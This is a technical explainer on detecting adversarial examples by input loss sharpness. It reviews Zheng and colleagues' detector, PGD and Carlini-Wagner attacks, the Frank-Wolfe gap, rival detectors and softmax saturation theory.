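# Detecting adversarial examples by how sharply the loss rises under small noise

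## Adversarial examples and the idea of measuring sharpness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph of a panda and added noise too faint for a person to see. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered copy a gibbon, with high confidence. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for text classifiers, speech recognisers and malware filters.

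One defense against adversarial examples is to screen inputs and reject suspicious ones. Some detectors do this by nudging each input slightly, measuring how much the model's loss rises, and rejecting the input if the rise is steep. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) built such a detector for text in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

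A classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a given label. For a label *y* it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to *y*. Suppose a model produces logits of 5, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox. Softmax gives cat a probability of 94%, and the loss on "cat" is about 0.07. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 3, 2.5 and 1, the predicted label is still cat, but its probability drops to 57% and the loss on it rises to 0.55, about eight times as high. The margin, meaning the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, shrinks from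 3 to 0.5.

During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on examples with known labels. Attackers and detectors keep the weights fixed and change the input. The loss then depends only on the input and forms a surface with a height at every possible input. A detector does not know the input's true label, so it computes the loss using the predicted label instead. The height of this surface measures the model's uncertainty in its prediction.

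### What counts as a small change

There are three common measures of the distance between two images. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values, which can stay small even if every pixel changes slightly. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these matches human perception exactly, but a small distance usually means that the two images look alike. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could make a classifier give any label they chose with a change as small as the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

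Small changes are harder to define for text because a word can't be changed by one percent, so attackers replace whole words. TextFooler, for instance, finds the words that most affect the prediction and replaces them with grammatical near-synonyms until the label changes. A change counts as small if it replaces few words and barely alters the meaning. But a language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and those numbers can change by any amount. Zheng and colleagues therefore make small changes to the embeddings. This lets their detector test points between words, which an attacker can't reach by swapping one word for another.

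### Two attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the highest loss within a fixed distance of the starting input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a change would raise the loss. PGD takes a small step in that direction, pulls the result back if it has strayed outside the allowed distance, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

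Here α is the step size, *L* is the loss on the label *y*, and Π pulls the input back within the allowed distance of the original image. The 2014 panda attack takes a single large step of this kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the loss climbs steadily and soon levels off. For some images they used 100,000 starting points, and the final losses still clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not find inputs with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

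The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label *t*. Writing *Z* for the logits, it solves

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

The first term keeps the altered input *x′* close to the original *x*. The rest is a penalty that falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and the constant *c* sets the balance between the two. The penalty stops falling once the target logit exceeds the other by κ. At κ = 0 this happens when the two logits are equal, so the attack ends up right at the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. At κ = 20 the attack continues until the target logit is 20 higher.

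So κ = 0 makes this a minimal-change attack, and a large κ makes it a high-confidence attack. DeepFool, another minimal-change attack, estimates where the nearest boundary is and steps to it. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) that in practice it then overshoots by about 2% to make sure the predicted class changes. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, regardless of where the boundary is, and often ends far inside the wrong class's region.

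The difference shows in the fooled model's confidence. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The classifier's confidence averaged 92% on unaltered images, 73% on DeepFool's adversarial examples, and 95% on those from a repeated gradient-sign attack, which is PGD without the random start.

### The two assumptions behind the detector

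Input sharpness is how much the loss on the predicted label can rise when the input moves a small distance. A detector that measures it works if clean inputs lie in flat parts of the loss surface and adversarial inputs lie in steep parts.

Zheng and colleagues give a reason for each assumption. Training lowers the loss on clean examples and does not include adversarial ones, so clean inputs tend to end up far from any decision boundary, where a small change has little effect on the model. Attackers want their changes to go unnoticed, so they stop once the label flips. This leaves the input just across the boundary, where a small change can flip the label back.

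A measurement from years earlier suggests the same thing. To find out why cross-entropy was such a poor objective for their attack, Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of a version of it for the target class. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, around the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example.

The claim about steepness assumes that attackers stop early, at the closest adversarial example, but the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require this. The claim about flatness is also weak, because some honest inputs are ambiguous. The ImageNet classifier that Xu and colleagues used had an average confidence of only 75% on honest photographs, compared with 99% for their classifier of handwritten digits. The ImageNet classifier therefore probably has more honest inputs near a boundary, which would cause more false alarms.

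In work on training, "sharpness" usually means weight sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the model's *weights* change, rather than its input. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that penalises weight sharpness to try to improve accuracy on new data. The two kinds of sharpness may well be connected. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone Can Improve Adversarial Robustness* reports that models trained with this method resist adversarial examples better than normally trained ones, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But weight sharpness describes a trained model as a whole, so unlike input sharpness, it cannot distinguish one input from another.

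### Rejecting an input or getting it right

A detector rejects suspicious inputs but leaves the classifier as fragile as before. The alternative is to train a classifier that labels altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues try to do this with adversarial training. At each step, they use PGD to find a high-loss version of every training example, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on that version. Against their strongest attacks, the resulting models kept 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10.

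Results like the CIFAR-10 one explain much of the appeal of detection. It requires no retraining, and refusing to answer is sometimes good enough. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies back to base when it detects a manipulated image. They add that an online service could catch an attacker's failed attempts and block the account before one succeeds.

How well detection works depends on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker doesn't know about the detector and targets only the classifier. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and searches for an input that fools both. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, add an intermediate case in which the attacker knows the kind of detector but not its exact parameters. This attacker trains a substitute detector and attacks that instead. They regard the unaware attacker as the weakest test,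 which any serious detector should pass easily.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives every input a score and rejects those above a threshold that its operator chooses. Suppose five clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and four adversarial examples score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector rejects three of the four adversarial examples, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five clean inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 1.0 eliminates the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 25%.

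AUC (the area under a curve that plots one rate against the other) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest input. The nine inputs above form 20 such pairs, and the adversarial example scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUC is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A detector with a good AUC can still be useless, because honest inputs normally far outnumber adversarial ones. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 98 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms. Some early detectors did far worse. Carlini and Wagner tested two that were trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 images, for which the designers had made no claims, the detectors had to flag 40% of honest inputs to catch 70% of adversarial ones, even though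 the attacker did not know about the detectors.

### Earlier detectors that looked for unstable predictions

The sharpness detector belongs to an older line of work. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes a class of "prediction consistency" detectors, which alter the input or the model slightly and check whether the prediction changes. One early version repeatedly switches off random parts of the network and counts how often the predictions disagree. Another, MagNet, passes the image through a second network trained to reconstruct non-adversarial images and compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction.

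Feature squeezing is the best-known member of the class and the simplest. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of colours in an image, or blur it slightly, and run the classifier on both versions. The score is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 2 (complete certainty about two different classes). They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of honest images would exceed it, then tried eleven attacks that took no account of the detector:

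| Images | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 4% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 5% | 96% |
| ImageNet | 86% | 8% | 94% |

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every adversarial example from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, 55% of those from the repeated gradient-sign attack and only 21% of those from the one-step attack. Xu and colleagues guess that the gradient-sign attacks make larger changes to the image, which mild blurring fails to undo. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) fits that guess, since it got past the detector just by increasing the strength of existing attacks. Some attacks may produce more confident mistakes, further from the decision boundary, but this can't fully explain the differences, because Xu and colleagues had tuned the Carlini-Wagner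 attack to produce confident mistakes too, with confidence of around 98%.

Feature squeezing tries a short, fixed list of changes, so an adversarial example that survives all of them goes undetected. According to Zheng and colleagues, early detectors for text had a similar weakness because they relied on hand-designed word swaps and deletions. The sharpness detector instead uses gradients to search for the small change that raises the loss the most.

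## How the detector computes its score

Zheng and colleagues' detector first runs the classifier to get the predicted label. It then searches a small region around the input for the point where the loss on that label is highest, and compares the result with a threshold.

### The search

A text enters the search as a table of numbers, with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and one column for each number in a token's embedding. Write *x*₀ for this table and *y*\* for the predicted label. The search tries to solve

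$$\max_{\|x-x_0\|_F \le \epsilon} \ \ell(x, y^*)$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the L2 distance applied to a table, so *x* ranges over a ball of radius ε around the input. The label *y*\* stays fixed during the search, even if the prediction changes. For example, if an attacker has altered a sports story so that it is classified as "business", the detector measures the loss on "business", which rises sharply when the search reaches an input classified as "sports".

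Zheng and colleagues define sharpness as the largest *increase* in the loss, but this objective gives the highest loss itself. To get the increase, subtract the loss at the starting point:

$$S(x_0) = \max_{\|x-x_0\|_F \le \epsilon} \ell(x, y^*) - \ell(x_0, y^*)$$

The highest loss and the increase in loss are nearly equal when the classifier starts out certain, because the starting loss is then close to zero. They differ more when the classifier starts out unsure. A prediction with 51% confidence has a loss of 0.67 before the search begins, so the highest loss is 0.67 more than the increase.

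The search uses PGD, the attackers' method, with the predicted label in place of the true one. Here η is the step size and *x*ᵏ is the point the search reaches after *k* steps.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step changes every number in the table by η, and the total distance moved is greater for longer texts. BERT, the language model in the main experiments, represents each token by 768 numbers. A text of 30 tokens has 23,040 entries, so a step of 0.01 covers a Frobenius distance of about 1.5. For a text ten times as long, the distance is about three times as great. The radius ε would cap this distance, but Zheng and colleagues give no value for it. They tried 1 to 10 steps with sizes from 0.002 to 0.02 and found that performance depended mainly on the number of steps multiplied by their size. This suggests that the search seldom reaches the edge of the ball, where extra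 steps would make little difference.

### Why every search has to get equally far

PGD finds a point in the ball where the loss is high, but not necessarily the highest, so the score is a lower bound on the true sharpness. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) likewise notes that the measured rise in weight sharpness is an estimate, because gradient ascent only approximates the maximum.

Underestimates would do little harm if the search found the same fraction of the possible rise in loss for every input. Suppose the loss can rise by at most 1.0 around a clean input and 2.0 around an adversarial one. If the search finds 60% of the rise for both, the scores are 0.6 and 1.2, and a threshold of 0.9 separates them. If it finds 95% for the clean input but only 45% for the adversarial one, the scores are 0.95 and 0.9, and the clean input looks more suspicious.

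Zheng and colleagues found that a fixed step size left different inputs at different stages of the search. To correct this, they needed a measure of how much further each search could raise the loss. The size of the gradient is unreliable for this purpose. It is zero at a peak inside the ball being searched, but the highest point in the ball often lies on its edge, where the loss is still rising outwards. The gradient can be large there even though no point in the ball has a higher loss.

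### The Frank-Wolfe gap

The measure they chose takes its name from an optimisation algorithm that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. At the point *x*ᵏ, the Frank-Wolfe gap is

$$g(x^k) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left\langle x - x^k, \nabla \ell(x^k) \right\rangle$$

where 𝒳 is the ball, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on *y*\* with respect to the input, and the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up the results". In other words, replace the loss surface by a flat plane with the slope found at *x*ᵏ. The gap is how much higher that plane gets anywhere in the ball.

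There is no need to search for this maximum. Split *x* − *x*ᵏ into (*x* − *x*₀) − (*x*ᵏ − *x*₀). The second part doesn't depend on *x*, so it comes out of the maximum:

$$g(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x_0\|_F \le \epsilon} \left\langle x - x_0, \nabla \ell(x^k) \right\rangle - \left\langle x^k - x_0, \nabla \ell(x^k) \right\rangle$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the best displacement of length ε points straight along the gradient, and its inner product with the gradient is ε times the gradient's length. Hence

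$$g(x^k) = \epsilon \,\|\nabla \ell(x^k)\|_F - \left\langle x^k - x_0, \nabla \ell(x^k) \right\rangle$$

The first term is the most the plane can rise from the centre of the ball to its edge. The second is the part of that rise the search has already achieved. PGD computes the gradient anyway, so calculating the gap takes almost no extra computation.

For example, with an input of two numbers, a radius of 0.25 and a constant gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, the gap starts at 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. Halfway to the edge along the gradient, at a displacement of (0.075, 0.1), the gap is 0.625. At the edge, at a displacement of (0.15, 0.2), it is zero, even though the gradient still has length 5.

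Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, lists the properties that make the gap useful. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at stationary points, where no direction inside the ball offers a first-order gain. Rescaling the input also doesn't affect it. For example, switching pixel values from a 0–1 scale to a 0–255 scale divides the gradient by 255 but leaves the gap unchanged.

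*Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that on a surface with many peaks, the gap is a local property with no general relation to the global optimum. Zheng and colleagues describe it as the distance between the current estimate and the global optimum, which is wrong for such a surface. The gap falls to zero at minor peaks as well as the highest one, and it is close to zero where the surface is nearly flat. At the start of the search, *x*ᵏ equals *x*₀, so the gap is ε times the gradient norm. If the classifier is almost certain of its prediction, the gradient and the gap are both close to zero, however steeply the loss rises further out.

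Zheng and colleagues print the closed form with √ε, but the derivation gives ε. The square root would be right if ε limited the *squared* distance, but their objective limits the distance itself. In the example above, the printed formula gives a gap of 1.25 at the best point, where the gap should be zero. With a radius of 4, it gives −10 at that point, but a Frank-Wolfe gap can't be negative. The derivation follows one in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which has ε without the square root. That paper uses an L∞ ball, where the first term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

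The convergence condition is a more important leftover from the L∞ version. Zheng and colleagues write that the search has converged at the edge when the displacement is proportional to the *sign* of the gradient. That holds for an L∞ ball, which is a cube. In a round ball, the displacement has to be parallel to the gradient itself, yet their PGD takes sign steps. On a constant slope, these steps stop slightly away from the best point. In the example they stop at (0.177, 0.177), where the gap is about 0.01. The gap would probably be larger for thousands of entries with very unequal gradients, so a detector that ran until the gap reached zero might never stop.

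### Shrinking steps and early stopping

The detector uses the gap to decide how far to move and when to stop. Its step size at step *k* appears to be meant as

$$\eta_k = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{g_{\min} - g(x^k)}{g_{\min} - g(x^0)} \cdot \eta_0\right\}$$

where η₀ is the initial step size and *g*_min is the gap at which the search should end. Suppose the gap starts at 1.5, the target is 0.5 and the initial step is 0.02. When the gap has fallen to 1.0 the step is 0.01, and when the gap reaches 0.5 the step is zero. The search also stops early once the gap drops below the target, which saves the remaining steps.

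The published formula for the step size has "min" instead of "max". The fraction equals 1 at the start, so "min" would make the first step size zero instead of η₀. The input would never move, so its loss would never rise. Zheng and colleagues write that the step size falls linearly towards zero, which fits only "max". Wang and colleagues also use "max" in a similar rule.

Wang and colleagues designed their rule for adversarial training. They lower the target gap from one pass through the training data to the next, so the network trains on weak adversarial examples first and strong ones later. Within each pass, PGD stops perturbing an example once its gap reaches the current target. The detector uses the same per-example stopping and adds gradually shrinking steps.

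There is some evidence that the gap tracks the progress of a search. When Wang and colleagues followed 20 random CIFAR-10 images through PGD, the gap fell steadily towards zero for all of them, while the loss levelled off at widely different values. A detector needs both a gap that ends at the same value for every image and final losses that differ between images. But their network, unlike most classifiers that need a detector, had gone through adversarial training, which smooths the loss surface significantly, according to *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020).

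On an ordinary classifier, the gap may well rise at first. If the input starts in a nearly flat region, the gradient grows as the input moves away, and the formula then makes the steps longer than η₀. The problem is worse for an input whose gap is below the target from the start, because early stopping ends the search before the first step and the measured rise is zero. That result is correct for a clean input, but the detector would miss an adversarial example that the classifier labels with equal certainty.

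Zheng and colleagues don't give their value of *g*_min, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. Their plots show that the adaptive rule brings the gaps of different inputs closer together than 10 or 20 fixed steps do, and their detector did clearly worse without the rule.

They also state that the search needs at most O(1/*g*_min²) steps, so halving the target can quadruple the number of steps. Lacoste-Julien proved this bound for the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which at each step moves a carefully chosen fraction of the way towards the highest point of the plane. The proof doesn't cover PGD with sign steps. Even if it did, a bound of this kind would be of little use for a search of at most ten steps.

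### Setting the threshold

Zheng and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and try thresholds at intervals of 0.01. They choose the threshold, and the number and size of the steps, using a validation set and adversarial examples made from it. Tuning the detector this way therefore requires knowledge of an attack, although computing a score does not. An operator could instead set the threshold from clean inputs alone by deciding how many false alarms to accept, as Xu and colleagues did for feature squeezing.

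### Other scores for the same idea

The simplest alternative skips the search and uses the length of the gradient at the input:

$$G(x_0) = \|\nabla_x \ell(x_0, y^*)\|$$

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, proposed a detector of this type because they expected gradient-based attacks to push images into regions where the loss is steep. The true label is unknown when the classifier is in use, so they replaced the loss gradient with the gradients of the classifier's outputs. Their detector computes the length of the gradient for each class and rejects the image if the largest exceeds a threshold. For their CIFAR-10 model, they set the threshold at 2.45 to reject about 5% of clean images. Using the loss on the predicted label would have taken less computation, because it requires one gradient instead of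 one per class.

*GraN* (2020) also uses gradient norms and the predicted label, but it takes the gradient with respect to the model's *weights*. It computes one norm per layer and feeds these norms to a small trained classifier. The result depends on how strongly training on the input would change the weights, so it doesn't measure input sharpness.

A score can also do without gradients, by adding random noise to the input and averaging the rise in the loss:

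$$A(x_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_0 + u_i, y^*) - \ell(x_0, y^*), \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each *u*ᵢ is a separate sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The score averages over these random directions, most of which may be harmless, whereas PGD searches for the worst one.

Two published detectors compute similar scores. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, add Gaussian noise and sum the absolute changes in the class probabilities. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) averages the effect of noise on the log-odds between pairs of classes. It treats each pair separately because a model confuses some classes more readily than others. The amount of noise has to suit the model. The ImageNet classifier that Yu and colleagues used could tolerate noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but their CIFAR-10 classifier could tolerate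 only 0.01.

The last alternative counts how many steps an attack needs to change the predicted label:

$$N(x_0) = \min\left\{k : \arg\max_y p(y \mid x^k) \neq y^*\right\}$$

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the number of attack steps needed to flip an input's label as a fast proxy for its distance to the decision boundary. An existing method of estimating that distance took about 1,150 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image in their tests. Their detector rejects inputs that flip in unusually few steps. One version needs no adversarial examples for tuning. It measures the mean and standard deviation of the count on 1,000 clean images and rejects any input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, for a false positive rate of 10%.

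Yu and colleagues use the same count but reject inputs that need *many* steps. They combine it with their noise test. To pass the noise test, an attacker has to push the image deep into the wrong class's region, and from there it takes many steps to reach another class. They argue that clean images always have boundaries nearby, although random noise rarely reaches them.

These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the number of steps depends on whether the attack aims for a particular class. Yu and colleagues report running times, which mostly reflect the number of steps. On ImageNet, an attack aimed at one chosen class took 0.4 seconds on clean images and between 1 and 3.5 seconds on adversarial ones. An attack that accepted any change of label took 4.5 seconds on clean images and less than 0.25 on adversarial ones, which fits the rule of Zhao and colleagues. A minimal-change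 attack leaves the image close to its original class, so almost any further change will restore that class, but a randomly chosen third class may be far away. This pattern didn't hold on CIFAR-10, where the attack aimed at a chosen class was quicker on adversarial images than on clean ones.

No standard metric for sharpness has emerged. *GradID* (2025) still describes finding a metric that separates low from high sharpness as a challenge. It proposes another metric, the intrinsic dimensionality of the gradients, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary.

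### Cost and access

A forward pass runs the model once to get its outputs. A backward pass computes a gradient and usually takes as much compute as one or two forward passes. In the table, *K* is the maximum number of search steps, *n* is the number of noise samples, and *N* is the number of steps until the label flips.

| Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
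| Highest loss found by PGD | up to *K* + 1 | up to *K* | gradients |
| Gradient norm of the loss on the predicted label | 1 | 1 | gradients |
| Average loss rise under noise | *n* + 1 | 0 | probabilities |
| Steps to flip, gradient attack | *N* + 1 | *N* | gradients |
| Steps to flip, label-only attack | often hundreds | 0 | predicted labels |

Zheng and colleagues list the amount of computation the search needs as a limitation of their detector. With ten steps, checking an input takes 20 to 30 times as much computation as classifying it. Noise samples are easier to process than search steps because the model can process them all at once, while PGD steps must run one after another.

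Counting steps usually takes longest on clean inputs, which make up most of the traffic. With a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues needed an average of 14 queries to the model for an adversarial image and 65 for a clean one. They point out that stopping at the detector's threshold, 35 in this case, and accepting the input would not change any verdict. On ImageNet the averages were only 1 and 4, which means few queries but also few distinct values to put a threshold between. The full detector of Yu and colleagues, which waits much longer for a flip, took about five seconds per clean image, compared with less than a tenth of a second for their noise test alone.

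Anyone who runs their own model can compute its gradients. An outside company that screens inputs for someone else's model may receive only probabilities, in which case it can use only the noise score or label-only attacks. If it receives only labels, it can still count the steps of a label-only attack, but on CIFAR-10 this took Zhao and colleagues an average of 252 queries per adversarial image and 744 per clean one. With text, both the PGD search and Gaussian noise change embeddings, so the detector has to feed the changed embeddings directly into the model, which an interface that accepts only words doesn't allow.

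## What theory predicts about sharpness and confidence

Nearly all of these scores depend on how the loss changes near the input. For a softmax classifier, the slope and curvature of the loss have known formulas, and both shrink to zero as the model's confidence approaches 100%.

### The slope of the loss

Write *z* for the logits and *p* for the probabilities. The loss on the predicted label *y*\* is

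$$\ell = -z_{y^*} + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising logit *i* increases the second term at the rate *p*ᵢ. If *i* is the predicted label, the first term also falls at a rate of 1. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore *p* − *e*, where *e* is the one-hot vector of the predicted label, with a 1 for that label and a 0 for every other class. The Jacobian *J* is a table of how fast each logit changes with each number in the input. By the chain rule,

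$$\nabla_x \ell = J^\top (p - e)$$

In the earlier example with logits of 5, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, *p* − *e* is (−0.06, 0.05, 0.02). When the logits move to 3, 2.5 and 1, it becomes (−0.43, 0.35, 0.08), a vector about seven times as long.

The entries of *p* − *e* always sum to zero, so the gradient can also take this form:

$$\nabla_x \ell = -\sum_{i \neq y^*} p_i \, \nabla_x (z_{y^*} - z_i)$$

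Each term is the slope of the predicted class's lead over one other class, multiplied by that other class's probability. These probabilities add up to 1 − *p*(*y*\*), so the gradient is at most 1 − *p*(*y*\*) times the steepest of these slopes. At 99.999% confidence, the gradient is at most a hundred-thousandth of the steepest slope, an effect called saturation.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give an exact version that uses the log-odds of a label, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]:

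$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

One study tried to trace a language model's answers back to the training documents responsible, using gradients with respect to the model's weights. The cross-entropy gradient equals the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct word. The most relevant words therefore contributed almost nothing to the cross-entropy gradient, because the model predicted them with confidence. In one case, the correct document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with cross-entropy and first with negative log-odds, which removes the factor 1 − *p*. A loss gradient can thus be tiny even when the influence is strong, and the same identity holds for gradients with respect to inputs.

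Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that saturation makes the computed gradient exactly zero once *p* rounds to 1. Multiplying every logit by a large constant can cause this without changing any predictions. PGD with sign steps can follow a tiny gradient but not a zero one, because the sign of zero is zero. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients were zero in almost every entry, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better.

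### The curvature of the loss

Differentiating a second time gives the curvature:

$$\nabla_x^2 \ell = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J + \sum_i (p_i - e_i)\,\nabla_x^2 z_i$$

Here diag(*p*) is a table with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *pp*ᵀ is the table of all products of two probabilities. The final sum comes from the curvature of the logits.

That sum disappears for ReLU networks, whose units output either their input or zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) shows that the first term is then the exact curvature everywhere except on the borders between regions, which take up no volume. The final sum remains for BERT, which isn't piecewise linear, but it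 also shrinks as confidence rises because of the factors *p*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ.

When the input moves in some direction, each logit changes at its own rate. The first term gives the curvature in that direction as the variance of those rates, with each class weighted by its probability. A variance can't be negative, so the loss never curves downwards within one linear region. The linear approximation used in the Frank-Wolfe gap therefore lies on or below the true loss surface there, and the gap can underestimate how far the loss could still rise.

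If the model is nearly certain, one class has nearly all the weight, so the variance is close to zero. For a predicted probability *p* of at least one half, the curvature in any direction is at most 2*p*(1 − *p*)‖*J*‖², where ‖*J*‖ is the most that *J* can stretch a vector of length 1. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 0.002‖*J*‖². *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound without the 2, but the curvature can be twice that when two classes are equally likely.

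Singla and colleagues also proved that the direction of greatest curvature lines up with the gradient when the model is confident and the remaining probability is spread evenly over many other classes. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by calculating which pixels mattered most to the loss, with and without curvature. The results were similar for confident predictions but could differ a lot for uncertain ones. So for confident predictions, adding curvature to the gradient gives little new information about which direction to search.

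### A two-class example

With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin *m*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \ell = \ln(1+e^{-m})$$

Suppose the detector's nudge lowers the margin by 2 for every input. The rise in the loss is then as follows:

| Input | Margin | Confidence | Loss before | Loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest input | 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
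| Honest borderline input | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| Adversarial example that has just flipped | 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 1.95 | 1.35 |
| High-confidence adversarial example | 12 | 99.9994% | 0.000006 | 0.000045 | 0.00004 |

The detector separates the typical honest input from the example that has just flipped, which scores more than 80 times higher. But the high-confidence adversarial example scores 400 times lower than the typical honest input, so any threshold low enough to reject it would reject the typical honest input too. The honest borderline input scores almost as high as the example that has just flipped, and a threshold of 1 would reject both.

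The same formulas are exact for more than two classes if the log-odds of the predicted label replace the margin. The log-odds never exceed the margin and, with ten classes, are at most 2.2 below it.

The example also shows why the slope and curvature at the starting point aren't enough to compute the score. For the typical honest input, the slope alone predicts a rise of 0.005, and adding the curvature increases the prediction to 0.010, but the true rise is 0.016. The quadratic approximation underestimates the rise because the loss at high confidence is close to *e*⁻ᵐ, so each unit of margin lost multiplies the loss by about 2.7.

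### When sharpness adds anything to confidence

Let *r* be the amount by which the nudge lowers the margin. If the margin has a constant slope around the input, *r* is that slope times the length of the nudge. The score is

$$S = \ln\left(1+e^{r-m}\right) - \ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

If *r* is the same for every input, as in the table, *S* always falls as *m* rises. Ranking inputs from most to least sharp then gives the same order as ranking them from least to most confident. AUC depends only on the order, so both rankings have the same AUC, and every sharpness threshold has a confidence threshold that rejects the same inputs. The detector could skip the search and use the confidence from a single forward pass.

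Sharpness therefore adds information only to the extent that slopes differ between inputs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, in their experience, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller when a classifier is confident, and can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are almost equally likely. The gradient of the margin tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

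These figures fit the formula. Differences in slope account for a factor of ten in the loss gradient, and 1 − *p* accounts for the remaining factor of at least 10,000. The gradient norm at the input therefore mostly measures confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed this while examining the detector by Yu, Hu and colleagues, which combines a noise test with a count of attack steps. Its version of PGD used the gradient itself instead of its sign, so it took tiny steps wherever the classifier was confident. With changes limited to 0.1, that attack succeeded 8.5% of the time using the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time using the margin, a far larger gap than usual. The detector counted attack steps with the same code, so its counts, which were meant to measure distance to the boundary, must have depended partly on confidence.

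A difference in slope can affect the loss increase found by a search more than it affects the gradient norm, because *r* appears in an exponent. Suppose the margin of the high-confidence adversarial example is ten times as steep, so that the nudge lowers it by 20 instead of 2. The margin ends at −8 and the loss rises by 8.0, far more than for any honest input in the table. The gradient norm at the starting point grows only tenfold and is still a fortieth of the typical honest input's. This is a good reason to search, provided that early stopping doesn't end the search before its first step. That could happen here, because the initial Frank-Wolfe gap is only about 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for the typical honest input.

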